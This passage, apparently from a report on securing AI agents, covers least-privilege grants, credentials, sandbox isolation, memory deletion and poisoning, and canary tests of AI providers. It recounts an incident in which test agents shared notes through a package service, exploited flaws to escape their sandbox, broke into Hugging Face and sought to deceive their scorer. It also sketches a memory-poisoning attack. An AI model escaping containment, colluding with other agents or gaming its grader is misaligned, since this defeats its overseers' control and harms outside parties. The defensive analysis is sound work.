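CaMeL and FIDES keep supplier A's prices from supplier B only if the interpreter works, the labels are right and every tool behaves as described. Engineers who limit access and isolate the system plan for one of these conditions to fail. They assume that an attacker controls both the model and its harness, work out what the two could access, and remove as much of that access as the job allows.

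The best argument for this approach is that nobody has to predict the cause of a failure. If the assistant's mail account can't write to B, the assistant can't email A's price to B, whether it has read a malicious message, misunderstood the buyer or found a shortcut. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, commented on such a shortcut. An AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. A filter for planted text would probably have found nothing. If the booking system had let the assistant change only its own user's bookings, the other customer would have kept their place.

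Limiting access also limits the possible loss. An assistant that can open only three bids can leak at most three, however badly it behaves. The wording of an email cannot change a file permission or a firewall rule. But the software that enforces these limits has flaws, and a group of AI agents found several in July 2026.

### Whose authority the assistant carries

An agent chooses its operations as it works, so an administrator setting its permissions can't list them in advance, as they could for an ordinary program. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys research on this problem and distinguishes the tools an agent can call from the actions it has authority to take. The purchasing assistant may have a tool that can email anyone, but a buyer who asks it to answer B's question has authorised one message to B. Zhou and Zhang call this a *grant*, in which the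 user delegates part of their own authority for one task under stated conditions. Finishing the task doesn't prove that the agent stayed within the grant.

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It includes a hypothetical case similar to the purchasing assistant. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

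Security engineers call this pattern a *confused deputy*, in which somebody with little authority gets a program with more authority to act for them. The ServiceNow leak was another case, since the agents processed an ordinary user's ticket with an administrator's permissions. The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and refusing any agent not on a register of approved agents. ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users* describes a further measure from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, in which each request carries a token that identifies both the agent and the user it is acting for. The mail server could then distinguish requests the purchasing assistant makes for this buyer from those it makes for the finance director.

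Permission for one step should not imply permission for the next. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it and sends it to an outside recipient. The assistant needs separate permissions to read the records, pass them to a hosted processing service, share the draft with the reviewer and send the report. Likewise, permission to read A's bid doesn't include permission to upload it to an outside analysis service.

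Text that the assistant reads can supply facts without authorizing actions. The company's supplier list can establish B's address, and B's email can establish a new delivery date, but neither can authorize adding a recipient to a message. Zhou and Zhang apply this distinction even to very short answers. Suppose the harness asks a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". That one-bit answer decides whether confidential data leaves the company. FIDES can let a planning model act on answers this short, but here the harness must also check that the source has the right to answer the question.

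### Choosing a plan that needs less

The principle of *least privilege* is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. For an agent, those permissions depend on how it decides to do the task. To compare the bids, the assistant could read them on the company's own computers or upload the whole purchasing mailbox to a hosted analysis service. The second plan may need every one of its permissions, so an engineer who only trims unnecessary permissions from it would not discover that the first plan needs far fewer.

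Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to search for a plan that fits the permissions it already has. Let Π be the set of plans that would do the job well enough, A(π) the permissions that a plan π requires, and G the permissions in the current grant. The agent looks for

π ∈ Π such that A(π) ⊆ G.

Suppose G allows the assistant to read the bids and write to the buyer. The local comparison fits within G, but the upload doesn't because it needs the rest of the mailbox and a connection to an outside service. If several plans fit, the agent should weigh how much each exposes against its cost and the user effort it requires. If none fits, the agent can ask for a specific extension or offer a reduced result. Some choices have no clear answer, since one plan may need access to a more sensitive file while another discloses a less sensitive one to an outsider.

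The manufacturer could give the purchasing assistant a separate grant for each of its two main jobs:

- To compare the bids, it may read all three bids and the tender notice, and write only to the buyer.
- To answer an email from B, it may read B's correspondence and the tender notice, and write only to B.

If the two jobs share no context, files or credentials, an instruction hidden in B's email reaches an assistant that can't open A's bid. The CaMeL program for the same email gave the same protection, but here the file store and mail server enforce it, so a mistake in the interpreter would not undo it. B's bid could still distort the comparison. The assistant writing to B also could not use the comparison, for instance to ask B to beat the best delivery date, so the buyer would have to write that message.

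### Credentials that expire, and a broker that keeps them

A *credential* is a secret, such as a password or digital token, that a service accepts as proof of permission. Anyone who steals a permanent credential can use it until somebody notices. The six agencies recommend replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete, and narrowing an agent's privileges for each part of a job. The assistant's credential for answering B would then no longer work the next morning.

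When one agent passes a credential to another, the second should not get more authority than the first. A type of token called a macaroon enforces this with a chain of keyed hashes, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The service signs the original token with a secret key, giving a signature s₀. To add a restriction, such as "only B's folder", the holder computes s₁ = H(s₀, restriction) and passes on s₁ in place of s₀. The next agent can add further restrictions the same way, but it can't remove this one because it can't work back from s₁ to s₀. The service checks the chain by recomputing it with the secret key.

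This guarantee covers only delegation. In some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, a model chooses the original scope by comparing the task's description with a list of permissions. If that scope is too broad, the cryptography will still enforce it.

A restriction can also disappear when software converts a policy into a credential. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an assistant to send one summary to Alice. The written policy records the content and the recipient, but the system issues a credential that merely permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would deliver anything to anyone. To rule this out, let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it, and E(M(P)) everything those controls would allow. The function α restates these effects in the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits.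 The implementation preserves the policy if

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

For the purchasing assistant, a general mail credential fails this test because it would let the assistant send A's price to B. Either the credential itself has to limit recipients, or another program has to enforce the limit before the request reaches the mail service. A system can also start failing the test without anyone changing the policy. For example, if a document converter starts sending its files to an outside company, it discloses data even though its name and inputs look the same. Zhou and Zhang suggest attaching an *effect contract* to every tool, listing what it may read, send and change. An incomplete contract would miss a leak, and somebody has to keep the contracts up to date.

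A *broker* can hold the credentials so that the agent never sees them. In SUDP, one of the systems in the survey, the user approves an exact description of an operation. The broker, which the survey calls a custodian, checks that the agent's request matches the approval and then carries out the operation with its own copy of the credential. With a broker, the coding agents in build pipelines would have had no secret keys to look up and send out. Planted text could still make an agent request a harmful operation that the grant allows, but the attacker could not steal the key and use it elsewhere.

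### Checks at every call, and withdrawing permission

Permissions change during a long task, so a check at the start isn't enough. In another hypothetical case from the six agencies, a customer-support agent keeps using the permissions it received at start-up. An attacker who has taken over its scheduling tool uses those permissions to reach the agents for billing and refunds. The agencies recommend that a central service approve or refuse each request as it arrives.

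Even if the system checks every call, agents can together exceed a limit that each one obeys. Suppose the buyer authorises one order of pumps, and the assistant passes the job to two other agents, each with permission to place one order. Each agent stays within its limit, but the company gets two orders. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves the order before placing it. The agent must check the record and make the reservation in one indivisible step, or two agents could both see that an order remained available.

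An order that times out creates a similar risk, because the supplier may have received it. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identifier so the supplier's system can detect the duplicate. An agent may instead split the order in two or try a different tool, and its new requests will not match the old identifier. The record must therefore list the first order as possibly placed until the supplier confirms whether it was. Like the query budget, this record must survive every reset.

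Withdrawing permission, or *revocation*, becomes less effective as a task progresses. It can stop the assistant from opening another bid, but bids the assistant has already copied need separate controls on their use, and cancelling a submitted order requires the supplier's cooperation. If B has already received A's price, revocation can't undo the disclosure.

### Layers of isolation

Access rules control requests to a service. An agent that can run its own code may try to bypass the service, so engineers also use several layers of isolation for the machine it runs on.

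The innermost layer is the *process*, a single running program. The operating system keeps each process out of the others' memory and can limit the files and network connections it uses. A *container* groups several processes and gives them their own view of the files and network. Containers start quickly, but all containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so one kernel flaw can expose them all. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the simulation software, which usually offers far fewer openings than a shared kernel. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers.

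Engineers can also create a fresh environment for each task and destroy it afterwards. This resets the machine as well as the model's context. If B's bid led the assistant to save a harmful script, the script would disappear before the next comparison, unless the assistant saved it in a shared folder or a cache that outlasts the environment.

A company that sells the purchasing assistant to competing manufacturers should give each of them separate machines, storage and keys, so that a mistake in one customer's environment doesn't expose another's bids. IsolateGPT, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, separates the applications within a single assistant in a similar way and passes their messages through a mediator. The six agencies add that agents should have no write access to their own logs, because a compromised agent could use it to remove evidence.

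The outermost layer controls *egress*, the traffic that leaves the environment. The only route out is a proxy, a server that forwards requests, and its default-deny rule blocks every destination that isn't on a list. The rule also has to cover domain name system (DNS) lookups, which convert a website's name into a numerical address, because the name in a lookup can carry data out. The choice of listed destinations matters too, since EchoLeak got data out through a service on Microsoft's approved list.

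The purchasing assistant's list could contain only the model's provider and the company's mail server. The mail server can send to any address, so the limit on recipients has to apply there. With this isolation, A's price could get out only through a message that the rules permit or a flaw in one of the layers.

### What official guidance asks for

CISA (2026) announced the six agencies' joint guidance on May 1. It recommends giving agents separate identities and expiring credentials, checking every request, isolating high-risk agents from one another and extending their access in stages. The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would be serious, such as network egress and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If a company required approval for every outgoing message, its staff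 would probably soon approve them out of habit.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out the purchasing assistant, whose job is to read confidential bids. The document gives no measurements of how well its recommended controls work, and the agencies acknowledge that methods for testing agents' security are immature. The checklist is sensible, but a company can't use it to work out which items would have prevented a particular leak.

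The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST released the paper on February 5 and asked the public which standards and technologies organisations were using, how to identify and audit agents, and how to limit prompt injection (NIST, 2026). It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper.

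In a later post based on those comments, NIST observed that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades. NCCoE was still inviting comments on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in mid-November 2026. (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper used "AI".) By then NIST had published a summary of the responses and a collection of resources, but no practical guideline.

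OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a 2026 top ten list of risks for agentic applications, which the six agencies include in their further reading. ADAPT describes an earlier OWASP document on threats to agents, including tool misuse, stolen privileges, false identities and tampering with messages between agents. The agencies recommend OWASP's work for planning defences, but caution that its separate list for language models, like other existing frameworks, may miss attacks specific to agents.

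### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The hardest test of this view so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. No outsider planted any instructions. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

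According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access. They needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service, Artifactory. In May, during training, an agent that needed an unavailable file left a note in this service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began to leave their own, using a credential OpenAI had given to all of them.

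In late June, agents exploited an unknown flaw to become administrators of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the service broke down on July 4, OpenAI took it offline, stopped giving new workloads the shared credential and blocked the flaw. It resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

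By the end of July 8, the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. The next day, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so the agent went through another flaw in the package service. Over the following days, agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and made the link public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

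METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents could post messages using only the permissions needed to install packages, because the package service was not designed to keep its users apart.

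The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The counts are therefore approximate, but they come from an outside group with unusually good access.

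OpenAI reports that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. One advantage of limiting access is that it doesn't depend on knowing what an agent wants.

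### Wrong settings and defeated barriers

Some of these failures came from how OpenAI had set up or maintained its systems. In others, the agents got past a barrier by finding a flaw that nobody knew about.

| Date | What the agents did | What allowed it | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Exchanged notes through the package service | A shared credential that let them write there | Wrong configuration |
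| June 26 | Became administrators of the service | An unknown flaw, reached with the shared credential | Defeated barrier |
| July 8–9 | Reached the internet | Another unknown flaw in the same service | Defeated barrier |
| July 19 | Broke out of a container and took over the machine beneath it | A publicly known kernel flaw that was still present | Late maintenance |

A company can fix a wrong configuration by following existing advice. If each agent had had separate credentials and private storage, no other agent could have read the notes in May. Hugging Face users' exposed credentials were a similar failure outside OpenAI. If those credentials had expired after each job, they would probably have stopped working before the agents found them. A company also needs protection from unknown flaws, which requires a second barrier that the same flaw doesn't break.

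Suppose two barriers each have a 1% chance of failing in an attack. If they fail independently, both fail in an average of one in 10,000 attacks. If both depend on the same package service, one flaw in that service defeats both, and the chance of both failing is again 1%. OpenAI's block on direct network access worked on July 9, but the package service provided another way out.

Isolation between agents matters for the same reason. If each of 1,200 agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. An agent in a separate environment would escape alone, but one with access to a shared message board could post its method for all the others to use. The purchasing assistant's two jobs would have the same weakness if they shared a notes folder, because the comparison job might leave A's prices there and the job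 that answers B's email would find them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. Network controls around each sandbox, and separate controls around the whole cluster of machines, restrict where that code can connect. OpenAI prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even through another service, though some may use a store of saved pages. It is also adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network limits, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent accesses them. These measures address the weaknesses in the table fairly directly.

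OpenAI also made changes beyond isolation. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions) as of security. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and it is revising that training. It has also extended automated monitoring of its models' reasoning, and it estimates that the current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a preliminary test, the instructions and harness that OpenAI uses in its products cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A lower tendency to attack doesn't limit what the agents could do if they attacked anyway.

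METR did not assess the repairs, which were outside the scope of its investigation. It has since counted 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst cases, with enough access to run the models involved and examine their training data.

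## What survives a reset

Three of the four views rely on resets, either of the model's context or of the whole machine. A reset helps only if it removes the state that matters. Lampson required a confined program to be memoryless, but a deployed AI system includes much more than one program. While the purchasing assistant compares the bids, supplier A's prices may reach several places that the harness doesn't clear when it discards the context. The table lists these places in order of distance from the model.

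| Where | What remains | Who might learn it | What clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache | Intermediate calculations for recent text | Another customer, by measuring response times | Expiry, or deletion by the provider |
| Accelerator memory | Fragments of the context and calculations | A later program on the same chip, or the machine's operator | Overwriting, or cutting the power |
| Product memory | Facts about the user and past chats | The assistant in later sessions, and anyone it tells | The user's deletion controls, in part |
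| Provider and intermediary logs | Prompts and responses | Staff, resellers, intruders and courts | Each company's own deletion schedule |
| Files and outside services | Notes, records and sent messages | Anyone with access to them | Deletion in each service |
| Weights of later models | Memorised passages | Potentially any user of the later model | Retraining without the data |

### Prompt caches

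A language model calculates a set of intermediate values for each token it reads. In most current models, these values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same ten pages, the values for those pages are identical, so a provider can store them after the first request and reuse them for the second. This technique, called prompt caching, saves a lot of computation for an assistant that resends a long conversation with every call.

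A cache can leak information between customers through response time, even though it does not put one customer's text into another's context. Response time is then a *side channel*, an observable by-product that reveals protected data. If an answer starts unusually quickly, someone has probably sent a text with the same beginning recently, and if customers share a cache, it may have been another customer. In 2025 Chenchen Gu and colleagues tested commercial services for this leak and detected caches shared between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI.

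How much a stranger could learn depends on how the cache matches text. Suppose all three suppliers fill in the same tender form, each digit is one token, and A's six-digit price comes right after wording that B knows. If the cache reuses matches of any length, and response times reveal the length precisely, B could confirm the price one digit at a time, with at most 10 × 6 = 60 guesses. If the cache matches only large blocks, and the price shares its block with a long passage that B can't predict, B would have to guess the whole passage as well. A bid on a standard form is therefore much more exposed than a page of free prose.

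Giving each customer a separate cache closes this channel, though it means repeating some computation. But the provider's customer is whoever holds the account. If a software company sells the purchasing assistant to fifty manufacturers and serves them all through one account, the manufacturers may still share a cache, and the software company would have to separate them itself.

### Accelerator memory

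Accelerators, the specialised chips that run most large models, have their own memory for the weights and the values calculated from the context. When a program finishes, the system may mark its memory as free without overwriting it. A later program that receives the same memory and reads it before writing to it could find fragments of the earlier program's data. Destroying a container or virtual machine doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the chip outlasts both.

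Switching the machine off and on again, Shumailov and colleagues' remedy for NVIDIA's processors, would clear these fragments. For the purchasing assistant, the fragments are probably a smaller risk than the provider's logs, because Supplier B would have to run its own program on the right chip soon after the comparison and then make sense of what it recovered.

### Personal details after deletion

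Persistent memory is supposed to survive a reset, so the harder test is whether a user can delete it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested this on five commercial agents: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal details, from a home address to a history of drug use. The values were rare but plausible, so an agent that later produced the right one had probably remembered it.

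The agents received these details in two ways. In ordinary conversations, the invented user asked for help with a task, such as writing an email, and mentioned the details without asking the agent to remember them. In the other version, the user pasted in a document containing phrases such as "remember this" and asked the agent to summarise or rewrite it.

Jarin and colleagues then questioned each agent in three conditions: with all its memory intact, after deleting the chats, and after deleting both the chats and the stored memories. They waited 48 hours after deletion because providers say that deleted data can take time to clear from their systems. Sometimes they asked directly for one detail. Other times they claimed that the request was urgent, or set a task that the agent could complete only by using the detail. The study took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026.

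All five agents disclosed some details after full deletion. Averaged over both kinds of conversation and both kinds of question, ChatGPT revealed the requested detail in 17.8% of answers, Replika in 15.4%, Copilot in 10.4%, Gemini in 3.7% and Claude in 2.1%. The surviving details included illnesses, drug use and experiences of harassment.

The next table covers only direct questions. It gives the percentage of answers that revealed the detail, before and after Jarin and colleagues deleted the stored memories as well as the chats. The table omits Replika because the paper's results for it before the memory deletion are incomplete.

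| | Ordinary conversation, chats deleted | Ordinary conversation, chats and memories deleted | Pasted document, chats deleted | Pasted document, chats and memories deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 | 45.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 5.0 |

Deleting Copilot's memories removed almost everything it had learned from the pasted documents but almost nothing it had learned in ordinary conversation. The page where users can view Copilot's memories listed about 40% of the 83 details after the pasted documents and none after ordinary conversations, so the delete button may remove only what that page lists. Nobody outside Microsoft can check this.

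Gemini's option for deleting memories was unavailable during the tests, so Jarin and colleagues deleted only its chats in both conditions. Something other than memory deletion, such as the 48-hour wait, must therefore have caused the fall in Gemini's figures.

Hidden memory was common among the other agents too. When the chats were gone but the memories remained, ChatGPT's memory page listed 39.8% of the details from ordinary conversations, while direct questions revealed 71.1%. Across the five agents, direct questions revealed an average of 21 percentage points more than the memory page did. Direct questions are not a reliable check either, because they can miss stored details. In one case, Copilot answered that it did not have the user's date of birth when asked directly, then disclosed it in response to another kind of prompt.

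These percentages are rough. The study used two invented people and free accounts, and the products may have changed since July. An agent is unlikely to guess a rare surname, but it might sometimes guess relationship status, which has only a few possible values. The lowest figures, such as Claude's 0.6%, could come entirely from guessing. Asking the same questions from new accounts that had never received the details would show how often agents guess correctly. But Jarin and colleagues used fairly simple questions and say that a more determined questioner might extract more.

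### Old conversations in new emails

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether remembered details could leave the product. Of the five agents, only Gemini would send email on its own in their experiments, so they had it write to an outside recipient. They counted a detail as leaked if it appeared in the email but nowhere in the current session. Gemini leaked details at a rate of 31.9%. It largely protected identifiers, but 59 of the 83 details leaked at least once, including the user's home address, mother's maiden name and immigration status.

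This test shows how memory can carry data across a reset. If the purchasing assistant saved A's terms to memory while comparing the bids, the harness would load them into the fresh context for answering B's email. A notes folder shared by the two jobs poses the same danger. Because the test ran with memory switched on, it does not show that deleted data can reach a stranger.

The company can avoid this by building the assistant on a provider's programming interface. These interfaces do not include long-term memory, which is why Jarin and colleagues had to work through the products' websites. The assistant will have such memory only if its developer adds it, and the developer can then see exactly what that memory holds.

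### Instructions stored in memory

Memory can also carry an attacker's text from one session into the next, which is called memory poisoning. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write an agent's choice of its next action as

aₜ ∼ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ).

The model chooses each action based on the user's request, the record of the task so far, and the memory. A reset clears the record but not the memory, so if an attacker has inserted a sentence into the memory, the model will also read it in the next task.

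Suppose B's email tells the assistant to remember that the buyer prefers suppliers with a five-year warranty, which only B offers. The assistant summarises the email correctly and saves the preference. The buyer then deletes the email, and the harness resets the context. A month later, the assistant compares bids for another order and favours B, because its memory contains what looks like the buyer's own preference. A detector scanning the new bids would find nothing, because the planted text isn't in them.

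FORGETMENOT shows that the first step works on commercial products. Several agents saved more when users pasted in text that they only wanted edited. The share of details stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot and from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude. Claude saved no identifiers from ordinary conversations but half of those in the pasted documents.

Those documents contained the user's own details rather than an attacker's instruction, so the study does not show a stored instruction taking effect later. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites persistent-memory attacks both in research and on deployed systems. Jarin and colleagues caution that many earlier studies used custom-built memories with weaker safeguards than commercial products, so their success rates may not apply to those products.

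A security test that starts every task with a fresh context and an empty memory can't detect this attack. It would record the session with B's email as safe, because the assistant did what the buyer asked and sent nothing out. To catch the attack, a tester has to keep the memory, run a later, unrelated task, and compare the result with that of the same task run with a clean memory.

Storing the labels from the third view in memory would help here. If the harness saved the warranty preference labeled as coming from B, a policy could keep it out of the ranking, or the buyer could see where it came from and delete it. If the harness saves only the sentence, the reset erases the record of its origin but leaves the planted text.

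### Purging memory and keeping data out of it

*Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, from a security guide by the American research organisation RAND, recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once the system no longer needs it, so that the data is unavailable to later sessions. According to RAND, this can prevent accidental reuse of dangerous queries, exposure of private data, and use of tool results from earlier sessions, which could include text from B's email.

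Disabling memory stops the assistant from using it but may leave the data in the database. Encryption protects the database if somebody steals it, but the harness has to decrypt the notes before the assistant can read them, so encryption doesn't protect against B's planted preference while the memory is in use. Destroying every copy of the key would make the notes permanently unreadable. A purge deletes the notes. A company that runs its own memory can then search the database for anything left, but a ChatGPT user can check only the memory page and the chatbot's answers.

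Keeping something out of memory is easier than removing it later, but Xu and colleagues find that current products make it awkward to keep things out. Users can switch memory off, delete individual memories afterwards, or use a temporary chat that doesn't contribute to memory. They have to choose the temporary chat at the start, so a buyer who realises halfway through that she has pasted in a confidential bid is too late to use one for that conversation.

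Xu and colleagues built a gate called FENCE to address this. Users choose categories of information in advance, and FENCE keeps any conversation containing them out of memory, though the assistant can still use the information during the conversation. The 15 categories come from 179 incidents in which people had wanted an AI system to forget something. In a trial with 15 participants, people found FENCE clearer and more trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. The trial result concerns people's experience of the gate, and a gate that recognises categories automatically can miss some, as the filters in the second view do. The purchasing department could use a simpler rule that bars any session that has opened a bid from writing to memory. The harness can enforce this by checking which files it has opened, without interpreting any text.

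### Planted secrets at AI providers

Some AI providers offer *zero data retention*, a promise not to store prompts and responses after serving them. Customers usually have to take this on trust. In 2026 HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, found a way to identify some of the providers that did not keep the promise.

Between July and November, Moore's team sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing *canaries*, unique planted secrets whose use reveals that someone saw them. The canaries included web addresses, links to private code repositories and credentials, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The credentials were keys to an empty account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, so nobody had an honest reason to use them. Moore put each canary in a single request to a single provider,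 so if someone used one, Moore could tell which prompt it had come from and which provider had received it.

At least three hosting companies showed signs of a break-in. Attackers used hundreds of the stolen keys, some within hours of the request, and made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. They looked for stored files and passwords, and tried to create their own accounts to keep access. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* adds that the companies were processing real customers' requests alongside the test prompts, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

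In some cases, the attackers had the key even though the provider had rejected the request before any model ran. Moore concluded that they were copying data as it entered the provider's infrastructure. This is a serious problem for the first view, because statelessness only restricts what a service keeps after it finishes a request. An intruder could copy every prompt on arrival even if the provider deleted them all on time.

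Other canaries exposed the companies that handled the data. Resellers on an AI marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Moore also recorded visits from a Chinese AI laboratory's systems to the planted web addresses. These visits followed more than half of the requests he sent to the laboratory's models from July to October, and about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so these settings gave no visible protection. Requests sent through some American hosting companies that resold the same models also led to these visits.

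A visit to a planted link long after the request means somebody kept the address, whereas a visit during the request could be a tool fetching the page. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that somebody in China opened 24 days after Moore sent it, and several devices opened later. One planted link turned up in a company's internal chat. Cybernews quotes Moore's explanation that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", meaning the first company to receive the prompt.

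### What the companies disclosed

Many developers reach these providers through OpenRouter, which offers access to hundreds of models through one account. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (November 22, 2026), OpenRouter announced that it had dropped three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter says that the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and it is adapting Moore's method for continuing tests.

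ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies the three providers OpenRouter removed as Together AI, Phala and Novita. This may be wrong, since OpenRouter had still not named them on December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that the three companies have published disclosures, but that nothing connects the disclosures to the removals.

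The disclosures, as ENTER.CO summarises them, are still useful because each describes a different kind of failure. Together AI said an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider had used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. Deleting the samples sooner would have limited that loss. Phala said an attacker had taken over a server while it was processing requests on October 21 and 22, and possibly until November 8. Deleting prompts would not have stopped someone who was already on the server. Novita said its own routing mistake had sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax's service between May 28 and November 11, so the prompts reached another company without a break-in.

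For organisations that can't run models on their own machines, Moore recommends buying directly from a large developer, but his results don't show how safe this is. Neither Cybernews nor UA.News reports a test result for such a provider, and Techno-Science notes that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations.

More than three hosts could have been compromised, because a canary reveals only readers who use it. Someone who stole prompts to learn pump prices and ignored the AWS keys would have left no sign. Stripping passwords and keys from prompts before sending them, a common remedy, wouldn't protect the prices either, because A's price doesn't look like a key and the assistant can't compare the bids without it.

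### Files, outside services and later models

An agent that does more than answer questions leaves copies of information in other people's systems. Gemini wrote details of private meetings into a calendar event, and the ServiceNow agents copied a restricted ticket into another ticket. OpenAI's escaped agents left messages for one another in a package service. Resetting the model's context deletes none of these copies, and destroying the agent's machine deletes only those stored on it.

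To clear the copies a task leaves behind, the operator has to know where they are. The harness carries out every tool call, so it could record the location of each file or entry the task creates, without the contents, and delete those files and entries when the task ends. Some copies will still be impossible for the operator to delete. The manufacturer can't delete an email from supplier B's mailbox, and an outside service may keep backups or have a legal duty to keep the record.

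Text from a conversation may also survive a reset in a future model, if the provider stores the conversation and later trains on it. Language models can memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them, and Jarin and colleagues describe reliable removal as an open challenge. They quote draft guidance in which the UK's Information Commissioner's Office acknowledges that erasing someone's data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

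A model is less likely to memorise a single bid among billions of documents than a text that appears many times, so the chance that a later model would reproduce A's prices is probably small. But the manufacturer can remove the risk only by preventing the training, either with a contract that forbids it or by having the provider delete the logs first. Novita's routing mistake shows how prompts can reach a company that isn't a party to the contract.

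### How to test an erasure

An outsider can't prove that no copy of a text exists, but a manufacturer could still learn a lot by combining the methods of Moore and of Jarin and colleagues. It would run a tender with invented suppliers and plant unique prices, web addresses and fake credentials in their bids. After the assistant had compared the bids, the manufacturer would delete everything it could and wait until the provider's stated retention period had passed. It would then question the assistant about the planted details and watch for anyone using the addresses or credentials. It would also ask the same questions from a second account that had never received the bids, to measure how often the assistant guesses correctly.

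Such a test needs many canaries. Suppose that a fraction r of prompts leaks, and that whoever obtains a leaked prompt uses its canary with probability q. If the leaks are independent, the chance that n canaries produce at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − rq)ⁿ.

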